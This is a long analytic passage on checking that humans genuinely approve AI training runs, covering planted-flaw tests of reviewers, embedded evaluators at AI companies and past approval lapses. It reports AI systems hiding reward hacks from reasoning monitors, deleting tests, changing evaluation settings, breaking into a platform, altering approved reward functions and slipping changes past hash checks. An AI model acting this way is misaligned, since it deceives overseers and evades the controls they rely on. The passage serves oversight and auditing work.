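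Godlee et al. also asked some reviewers to sign their reports, which had no effect on how many errors they found. This is a little discouraging, because approval rules rely on people taking more care over something they sign. But an AI company can hold its engineers responsible in ways that a journal can't hold its reviewers.

Training didn't help much either. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Some reviewers received training, in person or from a self-taught package. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

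These averages may understate how well the reviewers did. One unwitting participant in a *BMJ* test wrote to Times Higher Education that they had told the journal the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted. Counting the errors found would give this reviewer a poor score despite a correct decision. A fairer test would put one serious flaw in each proposal and score the engineer's decision and her reason for it.

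But the reviewers who would have let the papers through missed basic problems. In Schroter and colleagues' study, the error reviewers noticed most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper identified it, compared with less than 40% of those who didn't reject one.

### Programmers checking code

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. In one program, a function that should have converted numbers to base 16 used base 8. Developers who worked alone found a median of 50% of the planted problems.

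Developers who started from a review by ChatGPT also found 50% of the planted problems, although the review had already pointed out 42% of them on average. They concentrated on the lines that ChatGPT had mentioned and found hardly any other planted problems. They didn't save time either, because they had to check ChatGPT's comments.

The study used GPT-4, and a current model would find more flaws. But the habit of focusing on what the AI flags could be just as harmful with a better model, because nobody would look for the flaws it missed. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they have submitted their own, and an AI company could easily do the same with approvals.

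People also struggle to check an agent that does the whole task. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed the automatic checks, and sometimes passed them despite a silent defect. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling confident. Some ran only general checks that didn't reveal the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

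A reward function that rewards a model for deleting tests would also be a silent defect, because the model's score would go up and nothing would crash.

Telling reviewers that an AI wrote the code may not be enough to make them more thorough. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (*Same Scrutiny, More Time*, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all the code, but parts were labeled as AI-written. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at the code labeled as AI-written but scanned it no more closely. The code contained planted faults, but the researchers did not score whether participants found them, so it's unclear whether the extra time helped.

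Better evidence about how the agent did its work may help more. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), a paper on AI research and peer review, describes an experiment by Luo et al. on hidden flaws in research done by AI systems. Audits based only on the finished paper were accurate 53.7% of the time, in a balanced set of cases where guessing would be right about half the time. With records of how the AI had done the work, accuracy rose to 81.5%. An engineer who sees only the agent's summary is in much the same position as an auditor who sees only the paper.

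It's unclear whether any AI company or regulator has used planted flaws to test the people who approve changes to models. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands was a test of this kind, but its subjects were people using a coding tool. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says formal research on how developers oversee agents is still lacking.

### Why rare flaws are easier to miss

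Test results also depend on how often flaws appear. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published an experiment on simulated baggage screening. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

The best evidence from real work comes from a hospital. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms into its normal breast cancer screening over nine months. Fifty showed cancer, including some cancers that doctors had missed at the time, and 50 showed none. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a single session, knowing it was a study, and missed only 12% of the cancers.

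The two settings differed in how common cancer was, and also in that the radiologists' decisions in the test session could not affect a patient. The second difference should have made them less careful in the test session than in normal work. Of the 15 cancers missed in normal work, seven were found by all six radiologists in the test session, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

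An AI company that tested its engineers in a special session would probably also overestimate how many flaws they normally catch. An engineer who spends a morning reviewing 20 proposals and expects half to be flawed will look harder than she does on an ordinary day. The tester should therefore plant flaws only occasionally, in the proposals she reviews as part of her normal work.

People who miss rare targets still seem able to recognize them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but they could tell targets from other objects about as well as when targets were common. Smaller studies tended to report larger increases in the evidence needed, so the published average may be too high.

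The shift was greater when people learned after every case whether they had been right, perhaps because most of the feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. If the same applies to code, a company would probably do better to tell the engineer only about the flaws she missed than to confirm every correct approval.

How often each kind of flaw appears also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A company that always plants deleted tests may therefore teach its engineers to look mainly for deleted tests.

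Some misses in laboratory studies are only slips. According to *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), people who seldom see a target start to respond more quickly, and many of their misses disappear if they can correct their last answer. An engineer filling in a form should be less prone to such slips than someone pressing a key hundreds of times. A company could still let her withdraw her signature during the fifteen minutes before the run starts.

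### Does planting flaws make people more careful?

Many airport X-ray machines insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags, partly to keep screeners alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure apparently comes from covert US government tests in 2015. Covert tests usually involve the whole checkpoint, so some misses may not be the fault of the person at the X-ray screen.

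The same paper describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses of rare targets, including slowing people down and having them work in pairs. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback, though it also led to more false alarms. For AI approvals, the equivalent would be a few practice proposals at the start of the day, with immediate answers. Engineers would then probably reject sound proposals more often, which may be acceptable for the largest training runs.

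*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. A company that wants to catch more flaws might therefore do just as well by adding a second, independent review, but it would still need planted flaws to measure each reviewer's performance.

### How many planted flaws are enough?

Suppose the engineers at a company catch all n of the flaws that a tester plants. If they usually miss a fraction m of such flaws, the chance of this result is

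(1 − m)^n

If engineers miss 5% of planted flaws on average, the chance that they catch 59 in a row is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. So after 59 planted flaws and no misses, a verifier can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate for flaws of this kind is below 5%. If the engineers miss one, the same conclusion requires 93 planted flaws in total. Showing with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1% takes 299 flaws without a miss.

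Exposing a bad reviewer takes far fewer tests. Someone who misses half of all flaws has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching ten in a row. Since the reviewers in these studies often missed half or more, a short test may be enough for a verifier to find a serious problem.

Keeping planted flaws rare makes the test slow. If an engineer reviews ten proposals a day and 1% of them contain planted flaws, she would take 590 working days to see 59. A team of 20 would see that many in about six weeks, but the test would then measure the team's average catch rate rather than each engineer's. Each engineer would see only about three planted flaws, and someone who misses half of them would still have a 1 in 8 chance of catching all three. The company could give more planted flaws to the people who approve the largest runs.

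Planted flaws can also help estimate how many real ones reviewers have missed. Suppose reviewers find 12 of 20 planted flaws, and find 9 real flaws in the same set of proposals. If both kinds are equally hard to find, they have found 60% of the real ones too, and the total number of real flaws is approximately

9 × 20 / 12 = 15

So about six real flaws remain unfound. This estimate is rough, because finding 12 of the 20 planted flaws is consistent with a true detection rate between about 36% and 81%. That range alone means between 2 and 16 real flaws could remain.

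### Are planted flaws like real ones?

If real flaws are harder to find than planted ones, the estimate of six unfound flaws is too low. For example, if reviewers caught only 30% of the real flaws, the 9 they found would be out of 30, and 21 would remain unfound.

It's easy to plant flaws that are too obvious. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers to test AI reviewers, and had to discard the first set because the AI models found them too easily. The harder errors involved deleting information, such as how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The best single system caught 71 of the 100, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. For the Tuesday run, a tester could plant a similar flaw by removing from the agent's summary the trials in which the model had deleted a test.

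Litvak's results suggest that a company should use several different AI reviewers, though the count of 93 doesn't account for false alarms. AI reviewers may also be less varied than they appear. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine AI judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth only about two independent votes. Planting flaws is an easy way for a company to check whether its AI reviewers miss the same things.

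Testing approvers on real mistakes instead of planted ones would be somewhat less artificial. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on bugs that people had found and fixed in real software. The best reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs found before the code was accepted, but only 64.2% of those found afterwards. The bugs that human reviewers had missed were therefore harder for the AI too, so a test based only on flaws caught during review would be too easy.

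The AI reviewers also did much worse on a large company's private code, partly because more of its bugs took knowledge of the project to find. This suggests that an AI company should build the test from proposals that its own engineers approved and later regretted. The company could change the names and dates in each proposal and give it to engineers who had not seen it. There would be a limited number of these proposals, though, and the test would include only flaws that somebody eventually noticed.

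An agent trying to deceive the engineer could choose flaws she was likely to miss, so those flaws would be a harder test than any past mistake. The tester could imitate this by having a separate AI model write many flawed proposals and keeping those that fool other experienced reviewers.

Even if the flaws are realistic, the catch rate is an average, so it doesn't show that the engineer read the Tuesday proposal. Anthropic's testers became less likely to refuse dangerous commands as a session went on, and an engineer with an excellent record could likewise sign without reading at the end of a long day. Planting flaws at different hours would show whether this happens often. If she caught a flaw at 3:30 that afternoon, that would also be some evidence that she was paying attention at 3:50.

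### Testing people without misleading them too much

Researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed patches to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, to test whether the maintainers would accept them. They hadn't asked first, and in 2021 a senior maintainer banned the university from contributing code. The researchers said they had kept the flaws out of the kernel, but volunteers still had to recheck the university's earlier contributions, and the researchers withdrew their paper.

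The hospital study shows a better way to run these tests. All 14 radiologists agreed in writing to take part, and an ethics board reviewed the plan. Evans and colleagues invented names and record numbers for the inserted cases and blocked them from any official report. A radiologist who tried to report a cancer in one of these cases learned that it was a test. None of the radiologists said they had recognized an inserted case as unusual. They still missed 30% of the cancers, so tests can be useful even when people know to expect them.

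Engineers could give the same general consent when they start approving changes. They should also know what the company will do with the results. If managers punish every miss, engineers have a reason to look for signs of a test instead of flaws, such as by checking whether anyone has reserved chips for the run. They might also warn each other about tests. Some extra caution would help, since an engineer who suspects that any proposal could be a test has a reason to read them all.

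Keeping planted flaws out of production may be harder at an AI company than at a hospital, because an agent could copy the altered reward function into its shared notes or reuse part of it in another proposal. The copy would have a different hash, so the scheduler wouldn't block it. The tester should therefore keep the flawed code where other agents can't read it and, after the test, search the company's code for distinctive parts of it.

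### Who should plant the flaws?

Research managers are a poor choice for planting the flaws. They want proposals to go through and would look bad if their engineers missed many, so they would be tempted to plant easy ones. The agent that writes the proposals shouldn't plant flaws either, since it would learn which ones get past which engineers.

An outside auditor has less reason to make the test easy but may not know the code well enough to write a subtle flaw, so it would make sense to divide the work. Specialists who don't report to the research managers could write a large pool of flawed proposals, and the auditor could try them on outside experts to see how hard the flaws are to find. The auditor would then choose at random which proposals to use and when, and report how many the engineers missed.

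The auditor should also keep the timestamped list of tests. Otherwise, an employee caught putting a real back door into a model could claim to have been testing the reviewers. If the proposal's hash isn't on the list, that excuse won't work.

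## What can outside auditors establish?

An auditor needs access to the company's proposals, logs and staff to plant flaws, draw samples and question engineers. Until 2026, AI companies rarely gave outsiders that much access. Evaluators usually received a model shortly before its release, gave it tasks and reported what it did. This kind of evaluation could show how well the coding model from the Tuesday run writes software, and perhaps whether it deletes tests it can't pass, but not who approved the reward function or how carefully.

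Auditing a human's decision to approve a step requires examining the people, records and controls around the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that many safety risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model.

### How evaluators got inside

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with nearly the access of an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early attempts. The first was METR's test of Anthropic's monitors in March 2026, which one person carried out in three weeks. In the second, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluators couldn't query the model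 involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that every leading AI company give a team such as METR ongoing, employee-like access (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this regardless of what others did. Sam Altman made a matching pledge for OpenAI on September 12, and Elon Musk and Satya Nadella expressed general support.

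On September 18, more than 100 researchers and others signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions:

1. AI companies don't own or govern the evaluators, have no other significant business with them, and don't make payment depend on the findings. The evaluators keep full editorial control.
2. Each company hosts several evaluation organizations with different expertise, and they may disclose where they disagree.
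3. Evaluators can publish their methods, terms of access, findings and evidence. The company gets limited time to request redactions, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. Evaluators can also speak directly to its board.
4. The company can't retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and the evaluators' funding doesn't depend on pleasing it.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

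An auditor of approvals would need those private conversations to learn whether engineers feel free to refuse.

Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving METR this kind of access. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

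### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The agreements cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. In the first stage, they will see selected models and checkpoints, training data, evaluation results and monitoring records. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

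Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, which would be a serious problem in an audit of approvals. If an engineer told an auditor that she signs whatever the agent proposes, the auditor could publish this only if the company confirmed it or the logs also showed it. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo can at least say so.

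METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access and sample the run's checkpoints. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitors. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they don't meet Altman's pledge, because OpenAI gives each evaluator only the access it considers necessary for that evaluation. Former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. Limited access may well be enough to study one run, but not to check completeness.

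Apollo's work comes closest to covering approvals. An agent that changed a reward function after an engineer had approved it might count as subverting a control, but the study would not cover an engineer who skipped the approval.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze data.

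*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes internal measurements from training, the amount of computing used for different kinds of training, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could decline individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

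Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. This right was broader than the one in its October announcement, perhaps because the study had begun two months before the announcement. METR could say when redactions affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The missing evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Redactions had mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

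Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on commercial grounds. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report, which would at least let lawmakers see the evidence.

The most worrying detail for approvals is that Anthropic dropped part of the audit midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. That part was a planned check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety. An auditor of approvals would need similar figures to look for undeclared runs, and could not get them if the company were free to drop that part of the audit.

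### Two versions of the August report

On the same day, METR published its review of the report Anthropic wrote in August about the risks of automated research. In the public version of that report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

METR had also read the private version. Brinsa recounts that Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

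In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on July 15 was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The public statement was not false, but nobody could have known what it left out without reading the private version. A company could similarly announce that it knew of no unapproved training run, while adding in its private report that it had not checked runs on fewer than 100 chips. An auditor with access to both versions could point out the omission even if they couldn't publish the private report.

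Auditors can also catch simpler mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative answer. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence. A company would make a similar mistake with approvals if it counted every run without a recorded refusal as approved.

How much auditors can establish depends on the material they receive. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, under older terms that let the company veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions. Even so, a review of this kind can test whether an argument is coherent but is unlikely to find facts that the company left out.

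### What an audit of approvals would need

An audit of approvals would need different evidence from METR's study, because test scores and staff numbers don't show who approved a training run. The auditor would have to read the scheduler's log, approval forms, model registry and cloud bills directly, since the company's extracts could omit an unapproved run. The auditor would also have to choose which approvals to examine and which engineers to interview, and would need permission to plant flaws.

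Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments run continuously, and they list unannounced visits as an option. Either would make it harder for managers to prepare for an inspection in the way that commanders at Minot could.

METR's staffing gives an idea of how much such an audit could cover. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks at 40 hours a week have

2.5 × 11 × 40 = 1,100 hours

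Suppose auditors spend half their time, about 550 hours, checking individual approvals. If each check takes three hours, including a conversation with the engineer, they could examine about 183. If the sample is random and every approval in it is valid, they can say with 95% confidence that less than about 1.6% of the listed steps lack a valid approval. At a company with 10,000 listed steps, up to about 160 could still lack one.

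Redactions might be less of a problem for an auditor of approvals than they were for METR. METR's best evidence concerned how Anthropic makes progress, which competitors want to know. An auditor of approvals could publish the share of the sample that lacked valid approval and the share of planted flaws that engineers caught, and competitors couldn't learn how to train a model from either number. The company might still object to publishing the total number of runs. It would also be hard to explain why a particular review was careless without describing the proposal.

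### Testing one claim at a time

Apollo suggests that auditors start from specific statements about safety and try to verify or disprove them (Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). For example, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) gives four claims that a developer should be able to make about models that might work against it:

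- training did not reward subversion;
- strong tests found no tendency toward it;
- no model attempted it during internal use;
- the company would detect any reasoning about it.

The method is useful because a specific claim is much easier to disprove than a general assurance that the company is careful. It also prevents an auditor from writing a long report that never answers the main question.

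The corresponding claim for self-improvement would be "every adopted improvement was approved beforehand". An auditor would first have to settle what the words mean. "Adopted" leaves out abandoned experiments, which makes the claim easier to check but narrower than the Beijing red line. "Beforehand" could mean before the training or before the company starts using the result. On the second reading, an agent could train a model without permission and ask for approval once it worked. The auditor could then break the claim into parts:

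| Part of the claim | Possible test | Finding that would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval covers every way an improvement can enter use | List the models, shared prompts and tools in use on a date the auditor picks, and look for each one's approval | A prompt that hundreds of agents load, with no approval |
| Approval came first | Compare outside timestamps with the scheduler's log | An approval form for the Tuesday run that nobody timestamped until Thursday |
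| The company ran what the engineer approved | Compare hashes and repeat part of the run | The reward function that the agent changed on the third day |
| The approval was substantive | Interview approvers in private and plant flaws | An engineer who can't explain what she signed |
| The company would notice an unapproved improvement | Make a small, harmless one without approval | Nobody has asked about it a month later |

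The first part resembles the claim that monitors cover every setting in which a company uses its models internally. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that auditors test that claim. The advantage of the last part is that the auditor knows an unapproved change exists. If an auditor searched the records without knowing this and found nothing, there might be no unapproved changes, or the search might have been poor.

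A single exception disproves the claim that humans approved "every" improvement. If each of 10,000 steps has a 0.1% chance of a procedural slip, such as an expired signature, the chance of no slips is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000, so nearly every honest company would fail. Auditors would learn more by testing whether every run above a certain size was approved, and whether at most a small share of the smaller steps went ahead without approval. A regulator should set that share, because the company would have a reason to argue for a high one.

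### Required and promised audits

Illinois has gone further than California or New York in requiring outside audits. Its law SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the section that also makes them publish a safety framework. The audits start in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). But a company could presumably pass the audit without having any approval system, unless its framework or that section, which Charnock and colleagues quote only in part, calls for human approval of improvements.

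Companies have also promised audits under the September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that six of the companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have until December 31 to hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to measure the companies against.

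OpenAI believes its November agreements fulfill its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. If they do, a company can meet the deadline without asking anyone to look at its approvals.

### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Both see people's daily work, which a visitor might miss. But a bank can't choose or remove its supervisors, and the agencies that employ them can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff.

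Suppose an evaluator discovers on the second day of the Tuesday run that it has no valid approval. Charnock and colleagues recommend taking serious concerns to the board, and eventually to a government body if other mechanisms have failed. The run continues unless the board or the government body acts. Charnock and colleagues also recommend public reports at least every three months, but in that time a company could complete ten nine-day runs in a row, each with help from the model that the previous run produced.

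Evaluators don't need the power to stop a run to verify that humans approved it. Their job is to find and report unapproved runs, even if someone else has to act on the report. The lack of guaranteed access is a bigger problem, because a company that can end the arrangement or drop a check can keep evaluators from finding an unapproved run.

Evaluators also have a reason to be tactful. METR avoids one conflict of interest by refusing payment, but it acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Gyges adds that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and work in the same building as some of them. During the study at Anthropic, METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with the company, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying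 Goodfire for more than $5 billion before signing it as an assessor.

In its November review, METR publicly questioned whether Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold, so Gyges's conclusion that METR can't be a meaningful check seems too strong. But one unwelcome finding doesn't show how evaluators would behave if a company threatened to end their access. It would be hard to exclude everyone with ties to the industry, since much of the necessary expertise comes from there.

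A regulator could reduce these problems by assigning auditors to companies and paying them from a fee that all the companies share. Auditors would then not risk losing a client by reporting an unapproved run. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods to protect trade secrets. Banning auditors from joining the company for a year or two after an audit would also make a job offer less tempting.

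## How have approval lapses at AI companies come to light?

An approval lapse occurs when a company takes a step without the approval its own rules require, or does something different from what people approved or intended. Auditors have had little chance so far to look for missing approvals, so most public knowledge of lapses comes from the companies themselves and from people who have worked for them. Google has published figures on a mistake of its own, and journalists have reported an unapproved test at Microsoft. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may affect whether employees are willing to report a lapse, though the dismissal was not itself one.

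### Google's misplaced penalty

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this reasoning, or check it with software, to find out whether a model is cheating. This works only if the model writes down what it is doing.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking a shortcut to a high score without doing the task, such as deleting a test that the code would fail. If the scoring program can see the reasoning, it may mark the model down for mentioning a shortcut. The model can then protect its score by taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

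Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, features of the model's solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common, while words related to hacking became 61% less common. At the start, the model hid 11.2% of its hacks by leaving them out of its reasoning. By the end it hid 36.4%. If the 26% is a fair measure of how much hacking increased, the number of hidden hacks grew by a factor of

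1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1

In a comparable run where the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning it.

Google found the effect by going back to an existing small run that was not part of any production model. It's unclear how long the error had gone unnoticed or what sign-off a run of that size needed. Google now gives the case as an example of why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning.

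The usual checks on an approval might well have missed this mistake. If it was already in the code when an engineer signed the form, the hash on the form would match the code that ran, and a verifier who repeated part of the training would reproduce the mistake exactly. Both checks would pass even though the run differed from the one the engineer thought she was approving.

A simple test could have caught the error. Someone could give the scoring program two attempts with identical code, only one of which mentions a shortcut in its reasoning. If the scores differ, the program is reading the reasoning. A company could also use this error as a planted flaw.

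The error would also make later approvals less reliable. An engineer who searched a trial's reasoning for plans to delete tests would find fewer such plans, even if the model was deleting more tests than before.

By OpenAI's own account, its agents also departed from what people intended when some of them changed evaluation settings in July 2026.

### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models. According to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), the two companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reached a threshold needed a review before its first release or its use in another product.

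An investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in The New Yorker reported that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on people in India in 2022 through its search engine, Bing, without the board's clearance. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and the users didn't know they were part of it. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes the investigation's findings.

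Farrow and Marantz based their April 7, 2026 article on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. It appeared more than three years after the test, although the press had reported on the test before. If OpenAI advised against the test, some people there knew about it in advance. The public had to wait because nobody who knew told them, not because the test was hard to detect.

This evidence is weaker than Google's published account of its own mistake, because readers can't examine most of the interviews and documents. Microsoft said in 2023 that the companies had used their review process on several models, "including GPT-4", but that could be true even if the review took place after the test in India. A verifier would need to know the date of the board's decision and the date when a user first received an answer from the model. Microsoft's serving logs could provide the second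 date, if the company kept them.

A company might also argue that a small test isn't a release, so a rule has to specify how many users a test can involve before it needs approval.

The board reviewed the use of models, not their training, so the closest equivalent to its review in the Tuesday example is the decision to let the company's agents use the new coding model. The case shows that a joint board can do little if one member has the model and the servers. If Bing's servers had required a signature from each company to load the model, Microsoft would have needed OpenAI's agreement.

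### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) explains that Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Wang was a program manager.

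OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not linked the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation.

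The researchers gave their side in a letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts on social media. Their situations differed:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, OpenAI was still working out its policies for the investigation as it went along, and he tried to follow them as they stood.
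- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her this access for recruiting, and the letter says its IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. The letter says that he removed sensitive details before sharing material, and that board members and senior executives knew about the work. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

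All three denied leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a news site that published an article about the model on September 1. They pointed out that the article had undermined their own work. They also mentioned rumors about a shared board memo, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

The claim that OpenAI dismissed someone for sharing confidential information with METR therefore rests on Korbak's account of a conversation. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, but according to the letter, the company was still making them. A dated copy of the policy and Korbak's messages to METR would probably settle his case, and the IT department's records could confirm whether Wang had asked to lose her access. Without such evidence, it would be unfair to treat either account as proven.

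OpenAI has good reasons to control what its staff share, since it could hardly protect its secrets if each employee decided alone what to tell outsiders. It had also dismissed two other researchers who had worked on safety, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. But employees can't follow a strict rule unless they know what it is.

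Uncertainty about the rules could harm an audit of approvals even if OpenAI's decision was justified. Suppose an auditor asks the engineer in the Tuesday example whether she read the reward function before she signed. If a full answer might involve confidential code and she doesn't know whether she may discuss it, her safest choice is to say very little. Korbak and colleagues urge OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. For an audit, the company could name the auditor in writing and list the records and subjects that staff may discuss.

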